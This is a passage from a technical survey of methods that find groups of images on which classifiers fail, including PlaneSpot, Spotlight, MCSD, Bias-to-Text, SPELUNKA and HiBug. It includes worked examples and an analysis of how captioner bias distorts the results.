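When Eyuboglu and colleagues added the loss to the embedding as one more number, standard clustering often missed the error slices, probably because one number has little effect among hundreds. Domino solves this problem by raising the label and prediction factors to the power gamma. PlaneSpot, a method by Plumb and colleagues, solves it by reducing the embedding to far fewer numbers.

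PlaneSpot also takes one class at a time. It uses scvis, a program that biologists use to find rare cell types, to compress each image's embedding from the classifier's last layer to two numbers, and rescales both to run from 0 to 1. It then adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight w, and clusters the images by these three numbers with a Gaussian mixture. The weight serves the same purpose as gamma, but here the confidence is one of only three numbers.

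Plumb and colleagues chose two dimensions because clustering is generally easier with fewer dimensions and because people can look at a flat map. For example, a Gaussian that can stretch and tilt in any direction takes 9 numbers to describe in three dimensions but 8,384 in 128, which is far too many to estimate from a slice of fifty images. (Domino needs only 256 because its Gaussians can stretch but not tilt.) However, a flat map can't preserve every distance. Two groups that differ in the full embedding may land on the same spot, and no later clustering of the map can separate them.

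PlaneSpot ranks its clusters by the error rate times the number of errors. A cluster of 12 images with 10 errors scores 8.3, and a cluster of 200 images with 40 errors scores 8.0. This method therefore ranks a small, severe failure about as high as a large, mild one, and a practitioner who cares more about one kind should sort the clusters differently.

### Searching for one region at a time

GEORGE, PlaneSpot and Domino divide up all the images, although the practitioner only wants the bad parts. The Spotlight, by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, looks for a single region of the embedding where the classifier's average loss is high. The loss is a measure of error that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The spotlight is a ball with centre μ. An image with embedding x gets the weight

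$$k=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert x-\mu\rVert^{2},\,0\big)$$

so the weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge, and a larger τ makes a smaller ball. The method chooses μ and τ to solve

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i k_i\ge S$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on image i. The minimum size S is essential. Without it, the ball would shrink onto the one image with the highest loss. The search begins with a ball that covers the whole dataset and gradually lets it shrink. To find another slice, the method reduces the loss of each image in proportion to the weight it has just received and searches again.

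Unlike a GEORGE cluster, a spotlight can cover several classes. On ImageNet, d'Eon and colleagues found one spotlight full of tools and another full of dogs. The classifier recognised these general kinds of object but could not tell the specific classes apart. They didn't run GEORGE there because its clustering failed to split the 50 validation images of each class. They compared the two methods on a classifier that predicted perceived gender from photographs of faces. One spotlight found faces in profile, another found young children, and a third found faces in shadow. The three GEORGE clusters with the highest loss each mixed camera angles, lighting and hidden faces. The team made this comparison by eye and describes its results on chest X-rays as more ambiguous.

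A spotlight can mix waterbirds misclassified as landbirds with landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, because the loss doesn't indicate which mistake the classifier made. These two errors have opposite causes on a dataset like Waterbirds. Domino tends to keep them apart because it models the label and the prediction separately.

A ball is also a restrictive shape for a slice. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) adopt the common view that images fill only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space. Two points on a rolled-up sheet of paper can be close in a straight line but far apart along the paper, and a ball can include both. Their method, MCSD, therefore uses straight-line distance only to link each image to the ten images with the most similar CLIP embeddings. The manifold compactness of a slice is the average number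 of these ten neighbours that are also in the slice, taken over the images in the slice. It ranges from 0 to 10, and a random 5 per cent of the images would score about 0.5.

MCSD gives each image a weight w between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_i w_j\,q_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i\le \alpha n$$

where q_ij is 1 if image j is one of image i's ten neighbours and 0 otherwise, and α is the largest share of the n images that the slice may take up. The first sum rewards high loss and the second rewards compactness. Suppose the 100 images with the highest losses have an average loss of 3 but are scattered, with an average of 0.5 neighbours inside the slice. They score 300 + 50λ. Another 100 images have an average loss of only 1.5 but have 6 neighbours inside, and they score 150 + 600λ. The compact group wins as soon as λ is above 0.27.

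λ therefore does what gamma does in Domino. Yu and colleagues measured its effect on CelebA photographs of blond people, of which their classifier got 76.4 per cent right. Raising λ from 0.8 to 2 increased the slice's compactness from 3.7 to 8.1 and the classifier's accuracy in the slice from 18.1 to 33.8 per cent. All the faces they sampled from the more compact slice were of men. Classifiers trained on CelebA are known to do poorly on blond men, because most of the blond people in the dataset are women.

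To set λ, the team finds a slice on one half of the validation images and measures it on the other half. They then pick the λ that gives the highest compactness among those for which accuracy in the slice is at least 15 points below the average. This procedure needs no attribute labels, so someone tuning gamma could use it too.

It is less certain how well compactness matches what people find coherent. Yu and colleagues show that in CelebA it rises whenever the description of a group gets narrower, whereas variance, the usual measure of spread, should fall but sometimes rises, as it does from 36.2 for all blond people to 39.6 for blond men. But the pictures of blond men may simply be more varied, in which case the variance is right. MCSD's high compactness scores are also no proof that it works, since compactness is part of what it maximises. Its precision on planted slices, where it also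 beat Domino and Spotlight, is a fairer test.

MCSD returns a set of images but no rule for deciding whether a new image belongs to the slice, so the team trains a small network to do this. MCSD is also slower than Domino, taking 171 seconds on 16,811 images compared with Domino's 26.

### A direction instead of a group

*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) uses directions in CLIP's embedding space instead of clusters. For each class, it trains a linear classifier on the CLIP embeddings to separate the images that the original classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. The linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, and its weights give a direction in CLIP's space. Along this direction, the images go from ones the original classifier tends to get right to ones it tends to get wrong.

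The result is a ranking of all the images in the class, so a practitioner can compare the two ends and look for what changes between them. The same direction can also be used to rank phrases. This method doesn't require choosing a number of clusters, and the linear classifier can be tested on held-out images. If it can't predict the errors on those images, there is no single direction worth naming.

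The original classifier can fail on a class in more than one way, however, and a single direction has to average over these failures. If it fails on very dark and very bright photographs but does well on those in between, no direction from dark to bright separates its correct predictions from its errors. A clustering method could return the dark and the bright photographs as two slices.

### How many slices, and how large

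Every method that returns groups leaves the practitioner with a choice about their number or their size. The published settings are these.

| Method | What controls the number or size | Published setting |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Number of slices in the mixture | 25, of which it returns the few with the highest scores |
| GEORGE | Silhouette score | 2 to 10 clusters per class, with extra splits where they help |
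| PlaneSpot | Bayesian information criterion | Chosen automatically for each class |
| Spotlight | Minimum size S | 2 per cent of the images, repeated as often as one likes |
| MCSD | Maximum size α | 5 per cent of a validation set under 5,000 images, 1 per cent of a larger one, repeated |

The Silhouette score compares each image's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so it is high when clusters are tight and far apart. The Bayesian information criterion scores a mixture model by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for each extra parameter. Neither measures whether a person could name the clusters. On CelebA, GEORGE's best cluster for blond men had a precision of 0.14 with embeddings from the classifier's last layer and 0.93 with embeddings from BiT, a general-purpose image network. The Silhouette score was lower for BiT, so choosing by that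 score would have selected the far worse clusters. Sohoni and colleagues suggest choosing between clusterings with a small set of images that have attribute labels, when one is available.

When slices are too few or too large, a real error slice merges with images that the classifier handles well. Suppose the classifier gets 40 per cent of 30 waterbirds in bamboo right, and 90 per cent of all other waterbirds. A cluster that combines those 30 with 170 others has an accuracy of 82.5 per cent. The gap is now only 7.5 points, which falls short of a 10-point margin, and most of the images in the cluster don't show bamboo. The usual signs are a slice with two visible themes, or errors that all fall in one part of it. The remedy is to cluster that slice again. GEORGE does this automatically when it clusters UMAP maps. It divides each cluster into five and keeps a piece as a new cluster if the piece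 has a better Silhouette score and isn't tiny. GEORGE includes this step because ordinary clustering often missed small groups even when they were well separated.

Using too many slices splits one group into several with slightly different descriptions, each too small to measure accuracy reliably. Suppose a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time on every kind of image, and a method divides 2,000 images into 100 clusters of 20. The chance that at least one cluster has an accuracy of 70 per cent or less is about two in three, even though no error slice exists. When Sohoni and colleagues retrained a classifier of handwritten digits on GEORGE's groups, accuracy on the worst digit fell from 96.3 per cent with 5 clusters per class to 94.4 per cent with 25 and 90.8 per cent with 100.

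A split can also be informative. In a set of skin photographs, about half of the benign lesions had a brightly coloured patch beside them, which made them very easy to classify. GEORGE often divided the lesions without a patch into several clusters. In 70 per cent of runs, lesions that had needed a biopsy made up at least 77 per cent of one of those clusters and under 7 per cent of each of the others. The classifier did worse on lesions without a patch, and worse still on those that had needed a biopsy, so merging the clusters would have hidden the hardest cases. Before merging two slices that look alike, it's worth checking whether the classifier is equally accurate on both.

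Leftovers are slices with many errors and no common attribute. A mixture model assigns every image to a slice, so odd images that fit nowhere else can end up together. Spotlight and MCSD avoid this at first, but repeated searches will eventually return leftovers too, because each run returns the worst remaining region. To check a slice, a practitioner can compare its top images with random images from the same class. If the slice's images look no more alike than the random ones, the slice is probably a leftover. Domino generates phrases for leftovers too, so a sensible-sounding phrase is not evidence that the images share an attribute.

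## Captioning misclassified images and scoring keywords

Domino can name a slice only with a phrase from a predefined list. A captioning model generates a description of each image, so captioning the misclassified images can turn up words missing from that list.

### Bias-to-Text

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, turn this idea into a method called Bias-to-Text, or B2T. It takes one class at a time and has four steps:

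1. Caption the held-out images of the class that the classifier got wrong. The default captioner is ClipCap, which takes 0.13 seconds per image.
2. Extract up to 20 keywords from the captions, each one to three words long, using a program called YAKE. Simply counting the most frequent words gives a similar list.
3. Use CLIP to score how much better each keyword fits the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones.
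4. Compute the classifier's accuracy on the images that match the keyword.

The score of a keyword a is

$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{wrong}}}f(x)\cdot g(a)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{correct}}}f(x)\cdot g(a)$$

D_wrong and D_correct are the images of the class that the classifier gets wrong and right, f(x) is CLIP's embedding of image x, and g(a) is its embedding of keyword a. Both embeddings have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity between -1 and 1. The difference between two averages of these similarities can't exceed 2, but the published scores go as high as 7, so Kim and colleagues presumably multiply by 100.

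The subtraction serves the same purpose as Domino's subtraction of the class average. The word "bird" appears in many captions of misclassified waterbirds, but it fits correctly classified waterbirds just as well, so its score is close to zero.

The method takes little compute. Captioning CelebA's 19,867 validation images took about half an hour on one graphics card, and extracting and scoring the keywords took less than a minute.

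### Keywords on three datasets

The table shows some of the published keywords. The Waterbirds and CelebA classifiers are ordinary trained networks. The ImageNet classifier is CLIP itself, which assigns each image to the class whose name fits it best.

| Class | Accuracy on the class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy on matching images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 75.6% | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
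| | | tree | 1.45 | 41.7% |
| | | species | −0.05 | 74.2% |
| Landbird | 89.9% | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
| | | beach | 2.83 | 74.7% |
| | | pond | −0.47 | 87.0% |
| Blond (CelebA) | 86.0% | man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| | | player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
| | | actress | −1.28 | 83.3% |
| Ant (ImageNet) | 30.0% | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% |
| | | bee | 0.99 | 12.9% |
| Horizontal bar (ImageNet) | 70.8% | playground | 5.09 | 9.5% |
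| Stethoscope (ImageNet) | 69.1% | baby | 1.23 | 24.4% |
| | | stethoscope | −3.04 | 93.3% |

The top keywords for Waterbirds and CelebA are what someone who knew the datasets would expect. Kim and colleagues point out that these keywords describe the exceptions to the correlation rather than the correlation itself. For example, the keyword for blond people is "man", so the practitioner has to infer that blond hair is correlated with women in the dataset.

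The keywords are more dependable than their exact scores. Elsewhere in the paper, "forest" scores 2.27, and the top keywords are "bamboo forest" for waterbirds (3.61) and "seagull" for landbirds (3.10). Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the lists may come from different captioners.

The paper also doesn't explain how it decides that an image matches a keyword. Presumably the image's caption has to contain the word, in which case some of the groups must be very small. An accuracy of 44.4 per cent, for example, would result from 4 correct images out of 9, and with nine images the uncertainty is more than 30 percentage points either way. The keywords come from the captions of misclassified images, so every keyword matches at least one misclassified image, and a rare word can have a very low accuracy by chance. "Area", for instance, has an accuracy of 0 per cent for waterbirds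 and a score of −0.09.

Kim and colleagues sort Waterbirds images into groups using only the keywords that score above 1.0. On CelebA, the same cutoff would keep "man" and drop "player", although the classifier is even less accurate on the images matching "player". It makes sense to look at the accuracies for all 20 keywords and the number of images matching each.

The ImageNet keywords need more interpretation. CLIP often misclassifies ants as bees when the picture contains a flower, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it associates flowers with bees. They may well be right, but "bee" is also a keyword for ants, so the captioner mentioned bees in pictures labelled as ants. Either the captioner made the same mistake as the classifier or some of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels are plausible because the team found pictures of bees that ImageNet labels as flies.

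The stethoscope keywords have at least two explanations. Kim and colleagues think that CLIP mistakes a stethoscope near a baby for a dummy because the two objects look alike. The stethoscope may instead be smaller or half hidden in photographs of babies. The classifier is right on 93.3 per cent of the images matching the word "stethoscope", in which the instrument is presumably easy to see. The model does worse on the group that the keyword identifies, but this doesn't establish that it relies on the baby.

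### What the score measures

Kim and colleagues support the score with a correlation of −0.95 between the scores of the waterbird keywords and a measure they call subgroup accuracy. This measure is an AUC, the probability that a correctly classified image has a higher CLIP similarity to the keyword than a misclassified one. "Bamboo" has an AUC of 0.29. But the score is the difference between the average similarities of the same two groups of images, so it was almost bound to be strongly correlated with the AUC. The accuracies in the table are a more independent check, and they agree less closely with the score.

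A simplified case shows what drives the score. Suppose CLIP's similarity to "forest" is h for every image with a forest and l for every image without one. If forests appear in a share q_w of the misclassified images and q_c of the correctly classified ones, then

$$s=(h-l)\,(q_w-q_c)$$

The first factor depends only on how clearly CLIP recognises a forest. A word that CLIP recognises easily will outscore one it barely recognises, even if the classifier fails equally often on both groups of images. The second factor depends on the mix of held-out images. The classifier in the earlier example misclassifies 40 per cent of waterbirds on land and 5 per cent of those on water, and we assume here that h − l is 0.04.

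| | Official validation set | Training proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on land | 53 of 60 | 6 of 19 |
| Correct images on land | 80 of 206 | 8 of 259 |
| Score, times 100 | 1.98 | 1.14 |

The score falls by more than 40 per cent even though the classifier is the same. Kim and colleagues used the official set, which has balanced backgrounds. A practitioner whose data has the same background proportions as the training set should therefore expect lower scores, and a cutoff of 1.0 might miss the keyword.

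For the same reason, the score is a poor measure of a failure's severity. Sagawa and colleagues had used group DRO to raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by nearly 28 points. When Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained by group DRO, the score of "forest" fell only from 2.27 to 1.97. A network that makes far fewer mistakes can still make most of them in forests. The accuracy on matching images would show the improvement.

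A cutoff chosen for one scoring model also doesn't work for another. "Player" scores 0.35 with CLIP, 1.30 with OpenCLIP (the same design trained on other data) and 2.67 with BLIP-2. "Man" scores higher than "player" with all three, so the order of the keywords is safer to use than their scores.

### Comparing captions without using errors

Step 2 needs enough misclassified images to reveal a pattern. The Waterbirds experiment had about 65 misclassified waterbirds, but a classifier with an undetected shortcut may misclassify very few of the available images. In that case, a practitioner can caption all the images and compare the classes without running a classifier.

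In the Waterbirds training set, water appears behind 95 per cent of the waterbirds and 5 per cent of the landbirds. A captioner that mentioned water exactly when it appeared would reproduce these figures, and "water" would stand out. Words like "duck" would stand out too, because captions also mention what defines the class, so a person has to separate the spurious attributes from the class-defining ones.

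This comparison shows only that the attribute is associated with the label in the dataset. It is a good way to find suspect attributes to test, and it can find one that every held-out image shares with the training data.

Some uses of a model have no labels either. CLIP often serves as an image search engine, ranking pictures by how well they fit a query, and there is no right answer to compare with. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, designed a method of the same name for this case. It starts with a set of images of one concept, such as faces, and works as follows:

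1. BLIP, a captioner, describes every image.
2. A language model lists the objects and descriptors in each caption, and a clustering step merges terms with the same meaning, such as "tv" and "television".
3. The vision-language model under test ranks the images for a query.
4. For each term that occurs at least ten times, the method subtracts its share among all the images from its share among the k highest-ranked ones.

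The team estimates uncertainty by resampling the images 1,000 times and keeps a term if the 95 per cent interval for its shift excludes zero. By default, it reports only shifts of at least 5 percentage points.

Several models ranked images from FairFace, a dataset of faces, for the query "person". Among the images AIMv2 ranked highest, the term "Asian woman" was 18.7 points more common than in the whole dataset, and "smiling" was 12.3 points more common. AIMv2 also ranked smiling faces too high for the query "good".

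They then repeated the search for "person" on a second dataset, UTKFace. Of the 15 shifts they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both datasets. The exception was "smiling" for one version of CLIP, which went from −8.7 to +2.0 points. If each match were a coin toss, 14 or more of the 15 would match only about once in 2,000 attempts. However, the shifts are not 15 separate tests, because seven come from AIMv2 and some of the terms overlap. Some shifts also nearly vanished, such as "shirt", which fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. This is decent evidence that the larger shifts don't depend on one dataset.

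The paper's headline result is an average AUC of 0.93 over six queries, compared with about 0.79 for 16 cluster centres in the style of Domino. Parent and colleagues took the 16 terms with the largest shifts for a query and measured how similar each image was to each term. They then trained a small classifier on these 16 numbers to predict whether an image was among the top 5 per cent for that query. The AUC measures how well the classifier picks out those images, not the percentage of spurious attributes that SPELUNKA finds. With only two terms, the AUC for jewellery was 0.56, barely better than guessing.

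So the terms contain information about how the model ranks images. But the model ranks them using the same kind of image-text similarity, and 16 arbitrary words might also predict the ranking fairly well. The comparison doesn't include a baseline of arbitrary words.

A smaller experiment gives direct evidence that CLIP relies on colour. Parent and colleagues took photographs of televisions, turned a random half of them grey, and searched for "expensive" with CLIP. None of the top 20 images was grey, so SPELUNKA returned "black-and-white" as the term with the largest shift. Because the split was random, the two halves were otherwise alike on average, and only the colour can explain the difference. The FairFace results are weaker evidence, since people who smile in photographs may also differ in pose, lighting or age.

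The Waterbirds test shows much less. SPELUNKA extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent terms from the test images, which shows that the captioner mentions backgrounds but not that any background is associated with a class or affects a model.

### Using a language model to read the captions

Keyword counting treats "ocean", "lake" and "water" as unrelated words, and it splits a description such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person" into separate words. A language model can read the captions and propose a whole phrase instead.

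VisDiff, the algorithm in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023), compares two sets of images, which could be the right and wrong predictions for a class, or two classes. A language model proposes differences from the images' captions, and CLIP ranks the proposals by how well they separate the two sets. The ranking matters because a language model can propose a plausible difference that the images don't support. According to the paper, VisDiff is far from certain to find every meaningful difference, and errors in the captioner, the language model or CLIP may carry over into its results.

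LADDER, a language-driven method published in 2025, looks for descriptions of a classifier's errors. *GH-ESD* groups it with methods that first generate attributes in words and then search for the ones associated with poor performance. An attribute counts as an error slice if the error rate on the matching images passes a threshold. The language model's suggestion is therefore a hypothesis to be tested against the classifier's predictions.

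Summarising has a cost. In the table above, landbirds near the "ocean" have an accuracy of 44.4 per cent and landbirds near a "pond" 87.0 per cent, close to the average for the class. A language model that combined both under "water" would give a tidier description but hide the difference. (The numbers behind these two accuracies may be small, so the difference itself needs checking.)

Language models can also propose hypotheses without reading any captions. In *GH-ESD*, which deals with object detection, a language model wrote one set of hypotheses from a short description of the task and another from captions of the images. The hypotheses from the task description alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, those from captions reached 0.21, and both together reached 0.73. General knowledge of what makes objects hard to detect was apparently more useful than the captions. But experts had defined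 this benchmark's slices by examining real errors from several models, and many of these slices are familiar difficulties, such as one object hiding another. A spurious attribute like a copyright tag on some of the horse pictures would be much harder to guess from the task description "recognise horses".

### If the captioner is biased

All these methods audit one model with another that has its own faults. A captioner may mention women's clothes more often than men's, or describe patches of blue as lakes. Parent and colleagues argue that the captions still give the right direction for a shift, as long as the captioner mentions an attribute more often when it is present than when it is absent.

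Let α be the captioner's true-positive rate, the probability that it mentions an attribute when it is present. Let β be its false-positive rate, the probability that it mentions the attribute when it is absent. If a share p of the images has the attribute, the expected share of captions that mention it is

$$\alpha p+\beta(1-p)=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

When we subtract this expression for one set from the same expression for another, the β at the front cancels:

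$$\text{observed shift}=(\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true shift}$$

If a captioner has α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, and an attribute is present in 20 per cent of all images and 50 per cent of the top-ranked ones, the captions mention it for 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 22 per cent of all images and 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the top-ranked ones. The captions therefore show a rise of 18 points instead of the true 30, but in the right direction. The same captioner would mention water in 67 per cent of its captions for waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset and 13 per cent of those for landbirds, which is still a very clear difference.

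The formula describes averages, and the top of a ranking may contain few images. Parent and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed shift differs from (α − β) times the true one by at most

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\Big)\log\tfrac4\delta}$$

where n is the number of images in the whole set. For the top 100 of 2,000 images and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.15. The theorem then guarantees the direction only for observed shifts of more than 15 points, and just two of the 15 FairFace shifts are that large. The bound covers the worst case, however, and the resampling intervals are narrower.

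More seriously, the derivation uses the same α and β for both sets, but a captioner can be better than chance on each set and still have different rates. Suppose an attribute is present in 20 per cent of the images in each set and α is 0.7 in both, but β is 0.3 in the first set and 0.1 in the second. The captions mention the attribute in 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38 per cent of cases in the first set and 22 per cent in the second, so the method produces a false shift of 16 points. The method can even get the direction of a shift wrong. With the same α and β values, if the attribute is present in 10 per cent of the first set and 30 per cent of the second, the captions mention it in 34 and 28 per cent of cases.

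Unequal rates are quite likely, because the two sets differ in ways that also affect the captioner. A captioner that learned from many photographs of ducks on lakes may write "on the water" about a duck standing on gravel, but would rarely do so for a sparrow. A comparison between classes would then exaggerate the correlation between waterbirds and water. In B2T, the misclassified images may be darker or more cluttered than the others, so the captioner will probably make more mistakes on them too.

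The B2T results contain several such mistakes. Kim and colleagues also ran the method on ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially degraded ImageNet photographs. One keyword for the images with artificial frost was "window", because these images look like photographs taken through glass. For artificial snow, one keyword was "rain falling", and accuracy on the matching images was 0.9 per cent. On Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different incomes, the top keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave". The captioner had described a wardrobe in a dark room in Tanzania as a cave.

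Each keyword leads to a real group of errors but describes it incorrectly, so collecting photographs of wardrobes in caves, or of objects behind windows, would reveal little about the failure.

CLIP's score did not filter out these words. "Cave" scored 1.83 and "rain falling" 2.58. The score is not a very independent check on the captions, since ClipCap generates them from CLIP's embedding of the image. An image that CLIP represents as cave-like tends to get both a caption about a cave and a high similarity to "cave".

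In a more troubling case, Konforti and colleagues ran B2T on slices of CelebA found by their own method, CB-SLICE, comparing the misclassified images in each slice with all the correctly classified images of the class. Their classifier predicted whether a face was male or female. For a slice of misclassified women, B2T explained the errors with "native" and Domino explained them with "man". "Man" only repeats the classifier's mistake, but "native" suggests an ethnic cause, and Konforti and colleagues warn that such explanations could mislead people trying to fix the model.

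This is one example from a paper that proposes a competing method, and the slice matched none of the known error slices, so the right keyword isn't known for certain. The problem also comes partly from the set-up, because Konforti and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring keywords for each slice, even if none of them fit.

A practitioner can check the captioner by hand-labelling about 100 images in each set for the suspected attribute and computing α and β for each set. If 80 of the images in each set lack the attribute, a false-positive rate of 0.3 has an uncertainty of about ±10 percentage points and a rate of 0.1 about ±7, so a difference like the one above would be visible. If the rates are similar across the sets, dividing the observed shift by α − β estimates the true shift.

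Running a second captioner is an easier but weaker check. Kim and colleagues tried five captioners, and all of them produced "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", while only ClipCap produced "rainforest" and "lake". A keyword that several captioners produce is less likely to be one captioner's mistake, but captioners trained on similar web images can share associations.

### Attributes that captions leave out

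A caption usually describes the main things in a picture, and shortcuts are often something else. Suppose a captioner mentions a copyright tag in 2 per cent of the images that have one and never mentions it otherwise. About a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse pictures had a tag, so only 0.4 per cent of the horse captions, or two in 500, would mention it. The shift is in the correct direction, as the formula guarantees, but nobody would see it because two captions are fewer than SPELUNKA's minimum of ten.

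B2T would be even less likely to find the tag. The tag helps the classifier recognise horses, so most of the images it gets wrong have no tag, and a captioner has no reason to write "no copyright tag". Words with strongly negative scores can sometimes show what the misclassified images lack, as "actress" does for blond people. But B2T takes its keywords from the captions of misclassified images, so a word that appears only in captions of correctly classified ones never gets a score. Konforti and colleagues extract keywords from both sets, which solves this problem for attributes that the captions mention.

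Captions describe texture only if it has a common name. BLIP's captions included "plaid shirt", and SPELUNKA found "black-and-white" when half of the images were grey. The grain of a particular scanner or the blockiness of a compressed file has no everyday name, so captions from a model trained on ordinary descriptions will probably omit it.

The training text also limits how specific the keywords can be. ClipCap was trained on Conceptual Captions, which replaces many specific names with general ones. This is presumably why "biological species" is among the keywords for both classes of bird. If a classifier failed on one species, the keyword might be just as general.

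Captions can omit even an object's size, as in "a bird on a beach". Konforti and colleagues examined landbirds that their Waterbirds model had misclassified as waterbirds. The other methods' keywords described backgrounds, such as "beach" and "ocean", but the model classified about 80 per cent of landbirds on water correctly, so the background couldn't fully explain the errors. In one slice, the model had wrongly identified the birds as medium-sized, and about 94 per cent of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds.

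General captioners work poorly on specialised images. When Kim and colleagues ran ClipCap on chest X-rays, one caption was "broken nose". Satellite images got captions such as "city from the air", which fits too many of them to be useful. Kim and colleagues conclude that B2T needs a specially trained captioner in such fields. To reveal a chest drain as a spurious attribute, that captioner would also have to mention the drain and not just the disease.

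Telling the captioner what to describe can produce fuller captions. In *GH-ESD*, a language model first lists attributes that could make the task difficult, such as what is hiding an object, and the captioner then uses that list to describe each region of the image. This makes the captions easier to compare, although they can still omit attributes that aren't on the list.

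## Tagging every image and searching combinations of attributes

Tagging defines the attributes before grouping the images, while a clustering method finds a group first and names it afterwards. A practitioner lists attributes such as background or lighting, and a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text, like CLIP) picks a value of each attribute for every image. This produces a table with one row per image, and the practitioner finds error slices by computing accuracies in it. Because the table includes the images that the classifier gets right, the accuracy for each value can be computed directly, without a similarity score like the one in B2T.

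### HiBug

*HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) splits this work between a language model and a vision-language model. Its running example is a classifier that predicts whether the person in a photograph is wearing lipstick.

1. The user asks ChatGPT for attributes that describe human appearance. The reply lists names such as gender, age and hair colour.
2. BLIP, which can answer questions about images as well as caption them, supplies the values. To save time, it answers questions about a few representative images only, which the program picks by clustering.
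3. BLIP chooses the best-fitting value of each attribute for every image.
4. The program computes the accuracy for each value, or for each full combination of values, and reports those below a threshold such as the classifier's overall accuracy.

ChatGPT could suggest the values too, but it hasn't seen the images and might list values that never occur in them.

Every image has exactly one full combination of values, so there can't be more combinations to check than images. Going through 4,536 combinations in 20,000 images took about a second. But the slices are very narrow. One contains only young white men with brown hair, a pensive expression, no beard and no make-up. If all 4,536 combinations occur, they contain four or five images each on average, which is far too few to measure accuracy.

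HiBug also sorts its findings by cause. It reports a spurious correlation when an attribute and the classifier's predictions occur together often enough in the validation set. This is limited evidence that the classifier relies on the attribute. If few of the men in the photographs wear lipstick, even a perfect classifier will predict "no lipstick" for most men. Accuracy on men who do wear lipstick would be more informative, but establishing reliance would require changing only the attribute and checking whether the prediction changes.

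### HiBug2 and the pruned search

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in the first version. Most of its attributes described only the main object, and its attribute values overlapped. The values for age, for example, included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people ended up in different slices.

HiBug2 uses GPT throughout. It prompts GPT for attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, such as its sharpness. GPT also compares pairs of images from the dataset and lists their differences, which can reveal attributes that the task description would not suggest. Another prompt is used to find what could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT then drafts a list of values for each attribute, extends it after seeing some of the validation images, and tags the whole dataset. Tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 parallel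 requests, and the tags can be reused for every model tested on those images.

The search starts with single values and moves on to pairs, triples and so on. The number of combinations grows quickly, but adding a condition can never increase the number of matching images. If only eight images show snow at night, no triple that includes snow and night can match more than eight. HiBug2 drops every slice with fewer than 10 images and builds longer combinations only from the slices that remain. For combinations of four attributes, this was about 510 times faster than checking every possibility.

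Accuracy can't be used to shorten the search in this way, because it can rise or fall when a condition is added. In the invented Waterbirds example, the classifier was more accurate on land backgrounds than on water, even though the land images included its worst group. A search that dropped accurate slices early would have missed that group.

After the search, HiBug2 removes any slice on which the model does better than on a broader slice that contains it. It reports the remaining slices where accuracy is at least 20 percentage points below the model's overall accuracy. On 4,250 ImageNet pictures of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, it returned 1,086 three-attribute error slices for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. These are not separate faults, because Chen and colleagues found that retraining the ResNet on one slice also raised its accuracy on other slices that shared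 a tag.

One finding is that BLIP tends to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contains a man-made object, such as a zoo fence. The fence is a plausible spurious attribute. But zoo bears may also differ from wild ones in pose or distance from the camera, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the fence causes the mistakes.

Comparing several models on the same tags can help separate hard images from learned shortcuts. The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86 per cent on average among four object detectors, but by only 31 per cent among the three bear classifiers. A failure that all the models share is more likely to come from the difficulty of the images, and a failure of one model is more likely to come from its training data. (Models trained on similar data can share a shortcut, of course.)

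*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) replaces a list of attributes with RAM, a tagging model that attaches whatever common words fit an image, such as "grass" or "hang". For each class, PRIME drops the rare tags, which leaves about 100, and tests every combination of up to four. It reports a combination if enough images match it, if accuracy on those images is far enough below the accuracy for the class, and if every tag is necessary. A tag in a pair is necessary if removing it from the combination raises accuracy by at least 10 points; the threshold is 5 points for triples and 2.5 for sets of four. On 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes, with a minimum of 30 images and a minimum drop of 30 points, PRIME found 132 combinations in under five minutes. For example, the classifier got 86.2 per cent of the apes right, but only 41.9 per cent of those with the tags "black", "hang" and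 "branch".

### Attributes that nobody proposed

With tagging, every slice has a name from the start, so nobody has to guess what its images have in common, and anyone can look for the same tags in new images. However, a method can't find an attribute that nobody proposed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in HiBug and let users add attributes by hand.

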